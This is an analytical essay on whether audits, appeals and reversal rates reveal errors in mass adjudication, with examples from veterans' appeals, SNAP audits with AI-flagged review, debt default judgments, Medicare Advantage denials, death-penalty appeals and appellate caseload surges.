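Ghanem suggests five criteria for deciding how closely people should supervise automated security work: how serious the consequences are, whether anyone can reverse them, how urgent the action is, how easily someone can verify it, and whether an adversary may be trying to manipulate it. These criteria carry over to legal decisions fairly well. A demolition order would get a full reading before it took effect, while a small overpayment that the agency can recover next month would get a quick check afterwards.

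The Social Security Administration already reviews some disability claims less closely, but only those very likely to succeed. Its Quick Disability Determination process uses a predictive model to identify these claims so that the agency can skip expensive hearings. Lighter review is sensible here because a wrong prediction costs the government money but doesn't leave a disabled person without an income.

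Varying the depth of review addresses the problem of reviewers keeping pace by reading everything a little less carefully. But it requires sorting the cases first, and the sorting can be wrong. A $60 mistake that looks trivial to an agency may be a week's food for the household. Mistakes in the two-minute pile are also less likely to be corrected than before, so the agency would need to audit that pile at random to find out what it was missing.

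### What happened when a board tried random audits

Many federal agencies have adopted some form of quality review, and the programme at the Board of Veterans' Appeals has been rigorously tested. The Board hears veterans' appeals against the Department of Veterans Affairs' decisions on their benefits, mostly disability compensation. Veterans who lose there can appeal to the US Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims. About 90 judges historically decided some 50,000 cases a year, with more than 425,000 pending, according to Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans’ Claims System* (2019).

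The Board set up its quality review programme in 1998. It randomly selected 5–10% of judges' draft opinions, so neither the judge nor the veteran had any say in which were reviewed. A team of full-time staff attorneys read the selected drafts. If an attorney found a legal error, the team sent the judge a memo so that she could correct the draft before issuing it. The programme's stated goals were to measure accuracy and to reduce remands from the court.

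Random selection made the programme a natural experiment. The reviewed and unreviewed drafts should otherwise have been alike, so a later difference between them would show the effect of review. *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) compared the two groups using internal records on nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016. One of the researchers, David Ames, had run the Board's quality review office.

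They found that review had no appreciable effect. Veterans appealed reviewed decisions about as often as unreviewed ones, and the court remanded both at similar rates. The working paper by Ho and colleagues describes the same result as no effect on reversals. The estimates were precise, so the sample was large enough to reveal a useful effect.

Meanwhile the Board told Congress and the public that its decisions were 91–95% accurate, and it was still reporting 94% when the study came out. That figure was the share of sampled drafts in which reviewers found no error. Yet when veterans appealed decisions that reviewers had passed as error-free, the court remanded nearly three-quarters of them. Veterans and their lawyers choose which decisions to appeal, so that rate can't be applied to all passed decisions, and a remand doesn't mean that the veteran should have won. Still, the rate suggests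 that the reviewers weren't looking for the errors that mattered to the court.

Ho and colleagues conclude that the programme was ineffective "likely by design". The Board used the attorneys' findings both to correct drafts and to calculate the accuracy score that showed Congress how well it was doing. Every error the attorneys recorded therefore helped a veteran but lowered the score. The Board resolved this conflict by defining error very deferentially, which kept the score high and left most problems uncorrected. Ames told Stanford News that the Board was wasting some of its best attorneys on "an essentially arbitrary number".

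A lenient standard limits what review can achieve, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose attorneys review 1,000 drafts and flag 60, in line with a 94% score, and veterans appeal 10% of both the flagged and the passed decisions. Then 94 appeals come from passed decisions and six from flagged ones. The court remands about 70 of the 94. Even if the judges corrected every flagged error, remands would fall only from at most 76 to about 70.

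The narrow definition followed a complaint from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress. GAO (2002) said the score understated the Board's accuracy because it counted faults, such as formatting mistakes, that would not lead the court to reverse or remand. GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2005) reports that the department had by then taken steps to correct the calculation. Leaving out formatting mistakes was reasonable, but the errors that still counted didn't predict remands either.

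### Whether random audit was at fault

The evidence suggests that the review failed more because of the programme's standard and incentives than because cases were selected at random. Random selection gave the researchers two comparable groups, which let them discover that the review wasn't working. If supervisors had chosen the drafts that looked weakest, the reviewed decisions might have done worse in court simply because the cases were harder, and nobody could have separated that from the effect of the review.

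The experiment could not measure whether the prospect of review made judges more careful. Drafts were picked for review at random, so a judge worried about review would have had to take more care with all of them. Reviewed and unreviewed drafts would then have improved equally, and comparing them would not show the improvement. Shavell's argument for random monitoring depends on this kind of deterrence, with a penalty large enough to matter. Deterrence was probably weak at the Board, since the court went on remanding most of the decisions that veterans appealed, but the experiment can't rule it out.

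The study also doesn't prove that a stricter audit would have worked. In *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues wrote that the programme "failed on its own terms" and served to placate Congress, but they still favour quality review in a different form. They base their proposals on a pilot that Ames designed at the Board, and they want outside intervention and oversight by affected groups alongside the agency's own management. Ho and Marcus, who worked on the Board study, were also two of the three researchers whose report led to the Administrative Conference's 2021 recommendation. The researchers who studied the failure therefore don't regard it as a reason to give up on audits.

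### The Board's later quality checks

GAO reviewed the Board again in November 2023 and found it using much the same standard. GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023) describes attorneys using checklists to review about 300 randomly selected drafts a month. Out of respect for the judges' discretion, they looked only for errors that the Board called "undebatable". A majority of the attorneys and their chief had to agree before sending the judge a memo, which the judge could ignore. The Board didn't track whether judges corrected the errors before the decisions went out.

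In fiscal year 2022, the Board's attorneys found errors in 144 of 1,779 drafts under the newer of its two appeals systems, an accuracy rate of 91.9%. Over fiscal years 2019 to 2022, the court remanded more than 80% of appealed Board decisions in whole or in part. About three-quarters of the recorded reasons were that the Board had not explained its findings adequately. The Board's attorneys mostly found other kinds of error. The most common from 2020 to 2022, at 31% of errors, was that a judge had needlessly sent a case back to the department for more work.

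Board officials replied that the court rarely reverses a decision outright, that no statute defines an adequate explanation, and that lawyers for the two sides often agree on a remand in mediation before a judge has looked at the case. They are right that a remand is an uncertain sign of error, but court officials told GAO that when the department agrees to one, it is generally acknowledging a mistake or a need for more information. If the Board thought the court's standard was too vague, it could have studied the remands to find out what the court wanted, but it had not analysed their causes.

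The record-keeping was also poor. One official calculated the accuracy rate, nobody checked the work, and the Board had lost the original error data for two of the four years GAO examined.

Board officials reported in June 2024 that judges now had to answer each memo in writing and had rejected only 0.35% of the feedback between October 2023 and April 2024, according to GAO's *Board of Veterans Appeals*. That figure reflects only what judges said they would do, but it suggests that their resistance is not the main obstacle. If judges accept nearly every memo and the court still remands most of the decisions it sees, the memos must be missing the problems the court objects to.

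By July 2025, GAO had closed two of its four recommendations, after the Board wrote down its procedures, assigned a second official to check the calculation and began tracking judges' responses. The Board also renamed the accuracy rate the "quality assurance rate", which is less misleading. These changes make the score more reliable, but they don't make the test behind it stricter. The other two recommendations were still open. The Board had hired a consultant to help study the causes of errors and remands, but it refused to study whether its judges decide similar cases consistently, saying this could interfere with their independence.

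### A simulation of AI-flagged review

Random audits of food benefits go much deeper. Under the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), state auditors draw a random sample of households every month, re-examine their files, interview the recipients again and collect new information. The federal government uses the results to calculate each state's payment error rate, the dollars overpaid or underpaid as a share of all benefits. Under a 2025 law, states with a rate of 6% or more must pay at least 5% of the benefits themselves from October 2027. This gives states a strong reason to reduce errors, but also a reason to want their auditors to find fewer, the same conflict that undermined the Board's programme.

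Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, used the audit records in a November 2026 simulation to ask how states could get below 6%. In all the versions, an experienced worker double-checks some cases before the state pays. They differ in how the worker decides where to look:

- In ordinary review, a statistical model ranks cases by risk, and the worker searches chosen parts of the riskiest ones, such as income or rent.
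- In AI-only review, a language model reads every file and flags specific discrepancies, and the worker checks only those flags.
- In combined review, the worker checks the flags first, starting with the riskiest cases, and then does ordinary reviews of cases without flags.

Chohlas-Wood assumed that the AI would flag 80% of the errors visible in the file and that 80% of its flags would be right. In the model, a worker needs five minutes per flag and corrects 80% of the real errors flagged. An ordinary check of one part of a file takes ten minutes and has a 50% chance of correcting whatever is wrong there. The AI can detect a wage that a caseworker copied incorrectly from a pay stub, but not a job that the applicant never mentioned.

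Of the 27 jurisdictions that started at or above 6%, AI-only review brought 19 below it, ordinary review 25 and combined review 26. The counts depend on the assumptions:

| Assumption | AI-only | Ordinary | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main version | 19 | 25 | 26 |
| AI can see fewer kinds of error | 14 | 25 | 25 |
| AI can also see unreported and withheld information | 27 | 25 | 27 |
| AI flags 60% of visible errors, not 80% | 17 | 25 | 25 |
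| Workers correct 60% of real flagged errors, not 80% | 17 | 25 | 24 |
| Ordinary checks succeed 80% of the time, not 50% | 19 | 27 | 27 |

AI-only review falls short in some states because it can't catch errors that don't show up in the file. In California, it brings the error rate below 6% with about a tenth of the staff time that ordinary review needs. In Massachusetts, too many errors are missing from the file for it to ever reach that level, however many hours staff work.

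Combined review can also miss errors, because a worker who checks a flag doesn't search the rest of the file. A worker who confirms a small, flagged rent error can therefore overlook a large income error. This is one reason the District of Columbia narrowly missed the target. When Chohlas-Wood let workers search the rest of the file too, all 27 jurisdictions met the target, though usually at a higher cost.

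The largest claimed advantage of combined review is its lower cost. Where both methods reached the target, ordinary review typically cost about seven times as much. Much of that gap follows from the assumptions. A worker who checks twelve flags an hour, with 80% of them real and 80% of those corrected, fixes nearly eight errors. A worker doing six ordinary checks an hour would correct only three parts of a file even if every part checked contained a mistake, and most don't. If ordinary checks succeed 80% of the time, the gap shrinks from seven times to 2.8. Combined review stayed cheaper in most jurisdictions in every version that Chohlas-Wood tried, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size. Both methods also generally cost far less than the smallest penalty, so a state without a good AI tool would still gain from ordinary review.

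A simulation cannot show whether a real AI system would perform as assumed, and Chohlas-Wood did not test one on case files. The simulation also treats each flag as an independent draw. If caseworkers started using AI to read pay stubs, the checking system might overlook the same misread wages, and the 80% detection rate would be too high for those errors. In the simulation, a false flag takes up five minutes of the worker's time and does no other harm, but a real worker might believe it and cut a correct payment, or ask a family for documents it can't easily find. The simulation does not measure delays or wrongful denials.

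Two other choices make the target easier to reach than it would be in practice. The public records leave out households that turned out to be ineligible, so most states start with an error rate below their official rate. Chohlas-Wood also used hindsight to pick the best set of checks for each state in ordinary and combined review.

Chohlas-Wood proposes comparing AI flags with independent human assessments of the same files, then running pilots in which reviewers handle the flags as part of their normal work. Planting errors in those pilots would let a state measure how many mistakes both the software and the reviewer miss.

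## What appeals and reversal rates reveal about errors

Most courts and agencies have no random audit as thorough as the one for food benefits. They usually have a reversal rate instead, the share of reviewed decisions that reviewers overturn, which is easy to mistake for a measure of accuracy.

A reversal rate can't settle whether appeals bring most of the serious errors to light, because it comes only from decisions that somebody challenged.

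### Two agencies with the same reversal rate

Suppose two agencies each turn down 1,000 applicants. At each agency, 200 applicants appeal and reviewers reverse 40 of those decisions, so the reversal rate is 20%.

| | Agency A | Agency B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong decisions | 50 | 400 |
| Appeals against wrong decisions | 40 | 160 |
| Appeals against correct decisions | 160 | 40 |
| Share of appealed errors that reviewers reverse | 100% | 25% |
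| Reversals | 40 | 40 |
| Errors left in place | 10 | 360 |

Agency A rarely makes mistakes. Many of its applicants file weak appeals, and its reviewers correct every mistake they see. Agency B gets four in ten decisions wrong, and most of the people affected don't appeal. Its reviewers defer so heavily that they uphold three-quarters of the wrong decisions that are appealed.

The general relationship is:

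reversal rate = q × c + (1 − q) × f

Here q is the share of appealed decisions that are wrong, c is the reviewers' catch rate, and f is the share of correct decisions that they reverse by mistake (zero in the table). The sum is 0.2 × 1 for agency A and 0.8 × 0.25 for agency B. The formula does not include the share of all decisions that are wrong, which is what most people want to know. That share influences q, but so does everything else that affects who appeals. The cases that reach reviewers are therefore not a fair sample of the cases decided, which is the selection problem. Knowing the appeal rate as well wouldn't help here, since it is also 20% at both agencies.

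Comparing one agency with itself over time has the same weakness. Suppose agency A starts drafting its decisions with AI and its errors double to 100, while chatbots make appealing easier and weak appeals double to 320. If 80 of the 100 people it wrongs appeal and all of them win, reviewers reverse 80 decisions out of 400, so the rate is still 20%. A manager might notice that the number of appeals has doubled, but a surge of weak appeals alone would also raise that number.

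To tell the two agencies apart, someone has to check decisions that nobody appealed. Researchers and government inspectors have done this in a few places.

### Debt cases that nobody contests

When a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit, the other side can ask the court for a default judgment and may then enforce it by taking part of the defendant's wages. Defendants respond to only 6% of the debt-collection suits in the Superior Court of Los Angeles County. In the rest, nobody objects if the debt is too old or the sum is wrong, so court staff have to check the creditor's papers themselves. They have about four minutes per case to verify more than a dozen legal requirements.

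Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 cases in which the court had granted default judgment to companies that buy up old debts. The audit was part of a project to test an AI tool for court staff. At least three trained law students independently checked each case file, which averaged 55 pages, and the audit used their majority view on each requirement. Each check took 14 minutes on average.

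They found that 4% of the cases had defects that should have barred judgment altogether, such as a suit filed after the four-year time limit or no proof of how the company came to own the debt. In 10%, the company had asked for more than its original complaint allowed, so the court should have awarded less. In 32%, the company should have had to amend its papers first, for example because its evidence didn't support the address it gave for the debtor. A case can have more than one kind of defect, so the percentages can overlap.

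The sample included 92 randomly chosen requests for default judgment. Six had serious defects that should have barred judgment, but the court's own check rejected none of the 92. Six is a small number, but a check that works well would probably have caught at least one.

The 4% figure is also imprecise because it represents only seven or eight cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 8%. The court's staff review up to 30,000 debt default requests a year. If other creditors' cases resemble those of debt buyers, a 4% rate would mean up to about 1,200 judgments a year that the court should have refused. A defect doesn't prove that the defendant owed nothing, and every file in the audit contained evidence that the defendant had agreed to the debt. But defendants whose creditors sued too late lost even though they had a complete defence.

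An appeals court would see almost none of these errors, because someone who never answered the lawsuit is unlikely to appeal the judgment. In Shavell's model, the reason is that an appeal costs too much for the sum at stake. Whatever the reason, a near absence of reversals in these cases would not be evidence that the judgments were right.

### Refusals of medical care

Patients who are refused treatment have more reason to object, and they usually have a doctor who can help. Under Medicare Advantage, private insurers provide Medicare, the American public health insurance for older and disabled people, for a fixed payment per patient. The insurers require advance approval for many expensive treatments, and they save money when they refuse.

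Medicare Advantage insurers ruled on 52.8 million prior authorization requests in 2024 and refused 4.1 million of them in full or in part, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) by KFF, an American health-policy research organisation. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, or about 470,000. The insurers, who hear the first appeal themselves, at least partly overturned 80.7% of those, or about 380,000. Nobody appealed the other 3.6 million or so refusals.

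In 2025, the largest Medicare Advantage insurers refused 12% of non-urgent requests and overturned 67% of the refusals that patients appealed, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). Insurers don't have to publish how many appeals they received, so 2024 is still the latest year for which the share appealed is known. The drop from 81% to 67% may not be real, because the later figure leaves out smaller insurers and urgent requests, and KFF weighted the average by each insurer's enrolment.

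Patients and doctors probably appeal the refusals they expect to win, so applying the 80.7% reversal rate to the refusals that nobody appealed would probably overstate the number of errors, at another 2.9 million wrongly refused requests. An overturned refusal is also not always a mistake, because the insurer may have been right to refuse a request that lacked a document the doctor later supplied on appeal.

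In 2024, insurers overturned about 9% of all refusals on appeal and upheld about 2%. The other 88% or so were not appealed. Based on appeals alone, the share that would have been overturned if every refusal had been appealed could be anywhere from about 9% to 98%.

### What a random sample of refusals found

The health department's watchdog, the HHS Office of Inspector General, narrowed that range by taking a random sample. For its report *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), coding experts re-examined 247 refusals that 15 of the largest insurers had issued in the first week of June 2019, and physicians reviewed the cases that depended on medical need. They judged that 13.3% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules, with a margin of error from 8.9% to 19.3%. In 2019, insurers overturned more than 80% of the refusals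 that patients appealed, so an error rate estimated from appeals would have been about six times too high.

In the sample, insurers reversed every wrongful refusal that a patient or doctor appealed. Yet only 2.8% of all refusals were both wrong and reversed within three months, which left about four in five of the wrongful ones in place. The margins of error are wide, and some patients may have appealed later, but most of the people who would have won an appeal had not appealed by then.

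Patients with a good case still seem to have been more likely to appeal than others, as Shavell predicted. In 2019, patients and doctors appealed only 7.5% of all refusals, but insurers reversed roughly 21% of the wrongful ones, mostly after appeals. This tendency was much too weak, however, to expose most of the errors.

In the sample, about 11% of refusals still in place after three months were wrong, which is a better figure to apply to refusals that nobody appeals. If that share also held in 2024, insurers wrongly refused about 390,000 requests that nobody appealed, roughly as many as were overturned on appeal. This estimate is rough because a rule that took effect for 2024 restricted the criteria insurers may use.

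Which refusals count as errors is also partly in dispute. One insurer refused a $112 walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because the patient had received a cane within the past five years. Medicare's rules contain no such limit, so the reviewers counted the refusal as an error. But insurers may add some criteria of their own, and the inspector general couldn't always tell whether Medicare officials would have allowed the ones they used. For equipment as inexpensive as the walker, an appeal that takes a few hours of a doctor's time can cost more than the equipment itself.

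The inspector general also sampled refusals to pay for care that patients had already received, and 18% of those were wrong. In one case, an insurer's software matched a physical therapist's $108 bill to the wrong taxpayer number, so the therapist appeared to be outside the insurer's network. The insurer noticed only when the inspector general asked for the file, and then reported that the same fault might have affected 163 other bills. One successful appeal could have led the insurer to the fault, but only if it had investigated why the refusal was wrong as well as paying the bill.

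### High success rates and what they can prove

For some kinds of care, patients win so many appeals that the rate is alarming even though appealed refusals aren't a random sample. In June 2024, 19 insurers refused 12% of requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities, where patients recover after a hospital stay. Patients and doctors appealed 18% of those refusals and won 95% of the appeals, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*. The contractor naviHealth handled half of the requests, and insurers overturned 97% of its appealed refusals.

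Insurers reversed at least 17% of these refusals (18% × 95%). That is a lot for decisions about patients waiting to leave hospital, and it justifies investigating the first-stage decisions, but it doesn't show that 95% of the other refusals were wrong.

Reversal rates also vary too much to generalize from one setting to another. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* reports that insurers overturned 43% of appealed refusals for inpatient rehabilitation and 36% for long-term care hospitals. For rehabilitation alone, the rate ranged from 14% at one insurer to 86% at another.

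Patients' choices about what to appeal can't fully explain these differences, so the reviewer and the care taken in the first decision must matter too. If choices alone explained them, success rates should fall as more people appeal, because weaker cases would join the strong ones. Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, fit that pattern in 2022. People appealed 1.5% of refusals for medical equipment and won 64% of those appeals, while they appealed 20% of refusals for ambulance transport and won 26%. But among the private insurers in 2024, Kaiser had both the lowest share of refusals appealed (1.6%) and the lowest share of appealed refusals overturned (51%).

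### The same decision before different reviewers

Insurers may reverse more of their own refusals when an outsider checks the ones they uphold. In Medicare Advantage, a refusal that the insurer upholds on appeal goes automatically to an independent reviewer. There is no automatic outside medical review in Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, or in the marketplaces for individual insurance. Medicare Advantage insurers overturned 67% of appealed refusals in 2025, compared with 47% in Medicaid and 43% in the marketplaces. KFF notes the inspector general's suggestion that Medicare Advantage insurers look harder at the first appeal because they expect outside review. The three programmes cover different people and different care, so this explanation is plausible but not established. If it is right, a higher reversal rate is partly a sign of better review.

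Courts differ even more widely when they review the same agency. In *A Study of Social Security Disability Litigation in the Federal Courts* (2016), the law professors Jonah Gelbach and David Marcus examined disability claimants' lawsuits against the Social Security Administration. Federal judges in Brooklyn had been sending about 70% of these cases back to the agency, while those in Little Rock, Arkansas, had been sending back about 20%, though both courts applied the same disability law. Sending a case back does not itself award benefits.

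Some of the gap could come from differences between the agency's local hearing offices, or from better lawyers in Brooklyn who pick stronger cases. But the gap is so large that the courts' own habits and procedures probably account for much of it. If so, the injured warehouse worker's chance of getting her overlooked scan reconsidered depends heavily on where she lives.

This makes national remand rates hard to interpret. If Brooklyn and Little Rock each decided 1,000 cases, the combined remand rate would be 45%. If Brooklyn decided 1,500 and Little Rock 500, it would be 57.5%, even though neither the agency nor the judges had changed anything.

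### When behaviour adjusts to the court

People whose decisions are reviewed also adapt to their reviewers, so a win rate can stay steady even when the underlying behaviour changes. Stiglitz (2026), in *Deference Realities*, examined this possibility in about 500,000 published decisions of the Supreme Court and the federal courts of appeals since 1875. Legal experts labelled a set of cases by hand, and language models trained on those labels classified the rest.

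Stiglitz studied whether agencies win more often when the law tells courts to defer to them. The best-known rule of this kind came from the Supreme Court's 1984 *Chevron* decision, which required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Court abandoned the rule in 2024. Stiglitz found no consistent rise in how often agencies won after *Chevron*, or after an earlier shift towards deference in the late 1930s.

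One possible reason is that agencies took more risks. Suppose an agency defends 100 readings of various statutes and loses 30. The courts then become more deferential and would strike down only ten of the same 100. Knowing this, the agency also adopts 40 bolder readings and loses 32 of them. It has now lost 42 of 140 cases, so its loss rate is still 30% even though the courts are far more lenient.

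Changes in the Supreme Court's membership could also hide an effect. Stiglitz accounted for such influences where possible and calculated the results under best-case and worst-case assumptions for the rest. The range of 9% to 98% for Medicare Advantage refusals comes from similar reasoning. This is an honest way to treat a selected sample, though the range is often wide. Stiglitz's study also covers only published decisions, and courts leave many routine ones unpublished.

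Stiglitz instead favours the explanation that the formal rule has little effect on how courts behave. Judges don't have time to decide most cases afresh, so they are inclined to defer whatever the standard of review. When they care about a case, they can find a way around the rule. This is a problem for Schlegel's proposal that appeals courts should review AI-assisted rulings de novo, because judges who lack the time to re-examine the evidence may go on deferring.

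### Three rounds of review in death-penalty cases

In the examples so far, errors escaped review mostly because nobody appealed. American death sentences let us see what happens when nearly everybody appeals. A condemned prisoner can first appeal directly to the state's high court, then seek a second state review that can consider matters outside the trial record, such as what the defence lawyer failed to investigate. A federal court can then examine whether the conviction or sentence violated the Constitution.

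Liebman, Fagan and West (2000), in *A Broken System*, traced the 5,760 death sentences that American courts imposed between 1973 and 1995. They counted a sentence as reversed if a court threw out the conviction or the sentence because of serious error, meaning error that undermined the reliability of the outcome or otherwise harmed the defendant. For every 100 sentences that went through all three stages, the results were as follows:

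| Stage | Sentences reviewed | Overturned | Reversal rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct appeal in state court | 100 | 41 | 41% |
| Second state review | 59 | 6 | At least 10% |
| Federal review | 53 | 21 | 40% |

In total, courts overturned 68 of the 100. The 68% combines the reversal rates at the three stages. The share of all death sentences that courts had overturned by 1995 was lower, at 41% (2,370 sentences), because many cases were still under review. Only 599 had finished federal review, so the 68% applies to the others only if courts went on to overturn them at similar rates.

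The federal figure is the most informative about layered review because state courts had already upheld these sentences in two rounds of review. Federal courts still overturned 40% of them. If all the reversals were justified, the state courts had caught 47 of the 68 errors, or 69%. Their true catch rate can only be lower, since this calculation leaves out errors that all three stages missed.

Each later stage caught more errors partly because it could consider different information. At the second state review, the most common reasons for reversal were incompetent defence lawyers (37%) and prosecutors withholding evidence (16%). Direct appeals often can't detect such errors, because evidence that a lawyer never looked for, or that a prosecutor hid, isn't in the trial record. An extra layer of review is most useful when it brings in information that the earlier layers lacked.

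Latzer and Cauthen (2001), in *Another Recount*, called the 68% figure misleading because it combines reversed convictions with reversed sentences. A court that orders a new sentencing hearing hasn't cast doubt on who committed the crime. The outcomes after reversal support their distinction. Among 301 cases that state courts had overturned at the second review, 82% ended with a lesser punishment or none, but only 7% ended with a finding that the defendant was not guilty of the capital crime. Still, a mistake about the sentence is serious for someone facing execution.

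Liebman and colleagues also report that the same three stages found serious error in fewer than 15% of other criminal cases. Capital trials may go wrong more often, or reviewers may find more of their errors because condemned prisoners have every reason to keep appealing and judges may read more closely when a life is at stake. The comparison can't separate these explanations. If closer reading accounts for much of the difference, ordinary criminal cases contain many errors that nobody has found.

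### How innocent people fared on appeal

All these studies rely on a reviewer's opinion of what counts as an error. DNA testing offers an independent check, because it can prove years later that a court convicted the wrong person. *Judging Innocence* (Garrett, 2008) covers the first 200 people in the United States whom DNA tests cleared after conviction. All had been convicted of rape or murder, and courts had issued decisions on appeals or later challenges in two-thirds of the cases.

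Courts reversed the convictions of 14% of these people before DNA tests cleared them, or 9% excluding death-penalty cases. Garrett compared them with people convicted of the same crimes in the same states and years, whose cases involved no DNA testing. The comparison group's reversal rate was 10%, also excluding death-penalty cases. The difference was not statistically significant, so the innocent fared no better than a group that presumably included many guilty people.

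That is a problem for Shavell's screen, which works only if reviewers reverse wrong decisions more often than correct ones. But the evidence against his argument may be weaker than it appears. People freed by an ordinary appeal would seldom have needed a DNA test, so Garrett's sample leaves out many of the cases in which appeals worked. Some people in the comparison group may also have been innocent. Both problems would make appeals look worse at recognising innocence than they are.

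Mistaken eyewitnesses had helped convict 79% of the 200 innocent defendants, but no court reversed a conviction because of a challenge to an eyewitness's identification. Forensic evidence had helped convict 57%, and none of them brought a federal claim that challenged it directly. Of the 16% who had falsely confessed, half contested the confession and none succeeded. The defendants knew they were innocent, which is the private knowledge that Shavell's argument relies on, but they had no way to prove it. Many appealed on other grounds and left the false evidence unchallenged.

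Courts recognised that about a third of the 200 had been tried unfairly but held that the errors had not affected the question of guilt, according to the University of Virginia School of Law's *DNA Testing Marks Beginning of a New Civil Rights Movement*. Under this harmless-error doctrine, judges weighed each mistake against the rest of the evidence, which they sometimes called "overwhelming". But that evidence often included the same mistaken identification or false confession that had misled the jury.

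## Whether review stays thorough when caseloads rise

A reviewer can leave a doubtful ruling in place by deferring on the facts or by finding an error harmless, and a busy reviewer has more reason to do so. Some American appeals judges have suspected for decades that this happens. Judge Richard Posner wrote in 1996 that heavy caseloads had made the federal appeals courts more deferential to trial judges, though ten years later he thought the appeals courts had absorbed the extra work "relatively painlessly".

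Reversal rates fell over the long run as caseloads grew, but the mix of appeals was also changing. Separating the effect of caseload from the effect of that mix requires a court that suddenly gets busier for a reason unrelated to the cases under study. Huang (2011), in *Lightened Scrutiny*, found two such courts.

### The immigration surge of 2002

The Board of Immigration Appeals, a Justice Department body, reviews immigration judges' decisions on asylum and deportation. The 2026 immigration appeals rule set out to shorten its appeal deadlines. In February 2002, the Attorney General promised to clear the Board's backlog of about 56,000 cases. The next month, the Board extended a streamlined procedure to all asylum and deportation appeals. One member could now decide a case that would normally have gone to three, and could uphold a deportation order without giving reasons. The Board doubled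 its output almost immediately.

Much of the work then moved up to the federal courts of appeals. The Board was deciding more cases, ruling against more immigrants and leaving over half of its decisions unexplained, so a larger share of those who lost went to court. About three-quarters of the immigrants in the surge had first appeared before immigration judges in the Second Circuit, which includes New York, or the Ninth, which includes California. Appeals from federal agencies, nearly all of them immigration cases, rose from 237 in 2001 to 2,784 in 2005 in the Second Circuit, and from 1,054 to 6,870 in the Ninth (Newman 2017, *Response to an Unwarranted Accusation*). Total caseloads in both courts rose by more than 40%, and Congress added no judgeships.

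Huang measured reversals in civil appeals from trial courts, such as disputes over contracts, injuries and copyright. He didn't use the immigration cases because the Board's hurried decisions were probably different in quality from its earlier ones. Immigration appeals go straight from the Board to the courts of appeals, so the surge could not have changed the civil cases by crowding the trial courts. He left out criminal and prisoner cases because major changes in the law were affecting them at the time.

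The nine other regional courts of appeals that Huang included received far fewer extra immigration cases. A new Supreme Court ruling or a change of president would have affected them too, so they show roughly what would have happened in the Second and Ninth Circuits without the surge. Huang's data run from late 1997 to late 2005. His reversal rate is the share of all closed civil appeals in which the court reversed at least part of the ruling or remanded the case.

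From 1999 to 2001, before the surge, that rate averaged about 10% in the Second Circuit and 13% in the Ninth. Three years into the surge, it had fallen by about four percentage points in both, while the other courts' rates stayed fairly flat.

| Civil appeals included | Fall in the Second Circuit (percentage points) | Fall in the Ninth Circuit (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 3.8 | 3.9–4.2 |
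| Only those in which every party had a lawyer | 4.8–5.1 | 4.5–4.7 |
| Only those in which every party had a lawyer and the federal government was not involved | 6.0–6.7 | 3.6–4.0 |

The ranges come from two assumptions about how long the surge took to affect the courts. Huang ran the narrower comparisons because court staff handle self-represented appeals differently and the surge may have pulled government lawyers away from civil cases, but neither factor explains the fall.

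A four-point fall means that in every 1,000 civil appeals, about 40 people who would have won at least something got nothing. Reversals fell by nearly two in five in the Second Circuit and about three in ten in the Ninth. Huang warns against applying these figures to other surges, because cases vary in difficulty and courts handle extra work differently.

### An earlier shortage of judges

The Second Circuit had come under similar pressure a few years earlier. Judges began leaving in 1996, and the Senate was slow to confirm their replacements. By the spring of 1998, five of the 13 seats were empty and the chief judge had declared an emergency. Reversals fell sharply while the seats were vacant and recovered after four new judges arrived later that year.

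This episode makes some other explanations less likely. The departures and the new appointments both increased the share of Democratic appointees, so a political shift can't easily explain why reversals fell and then rose. A change in the formal standards of review could explain the pattern only if it was undone within about two years. In the neighbouring Third Circuit, a court of similar size, reversals stayed roughly level through both the vacancies and the surge.

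Huang's results suggest that Shavell's condition for useful appeals depends on how much time reviewers have. Suppose a court gets busier, and the chance that it reverses a wrong decision on appeal falls from 80% to 48%. In a $10,000 dispute, the appeal is then worth $4,800 on average instead of $8,000. A person who would have to spend $6,000 on the appeal would now do better financially to accept the wrong decision.

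The parties in Huang's study don't seem to have noticed that their chances had changed. Civil appeals in the two busy courts kept declining gradually, as they did elsewhere. The courts also kept citing the same standards of review, so a reader of their opinions would have seen nothing unusual. Huang calls these differences between courts "silent splits". The Supreme Court is unlikely to correct them because it looks for courts that state different rules, and here the courts state the same rule but some apply it more strictly than others.

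### Whether fewer reversals mean worse decisions

Huang doesn't claim that every missing reversal left an error uncorrected, and his records don't show whether the trial judges' rulings were right. He also suggests that deferring more to trial judges may be sensible when a court is short of time. An appeals judge's main advantage over a trial judge is having longer to think, and without it, overruling more often may introduce mistakes.

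If Huang is right, requiring de novo review of AI-assisted rulings, as Schlegel proposes, could backfire in a court without enough judges. But even sensible deference leaves the trial judge's errors in place, so the appeals stage adds less protection than it did before.

Lavie (2016), in *Appellate Courts and Caseload Pressure*, studied the same surge but found that Ninth Circuit judges coped partly by writing fewer dissents. The Second Circuit reversed fewer cases and took longer to decide them. Lavie attributed the difference to the courts' habits. The Ninth's flexible procedures let it save time in several ways, whereas the Second was committed to safeguards such as offering oral argument in most cases, so the quality of its decisions suffered instead.

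Newman, a judge and former chief judge of the Second Circuit, objected strongly. He accepted Lavie's estimate that the court's civil reversal rate had fallen by 1.3 percentage points, but thought such a small change most likely came from a slightly different mix of cases. Lavie had conceded that he couldn't rule this out. Newman also pointed out that Lavie hadn't identified any decision that the court should have reversed but didn't.

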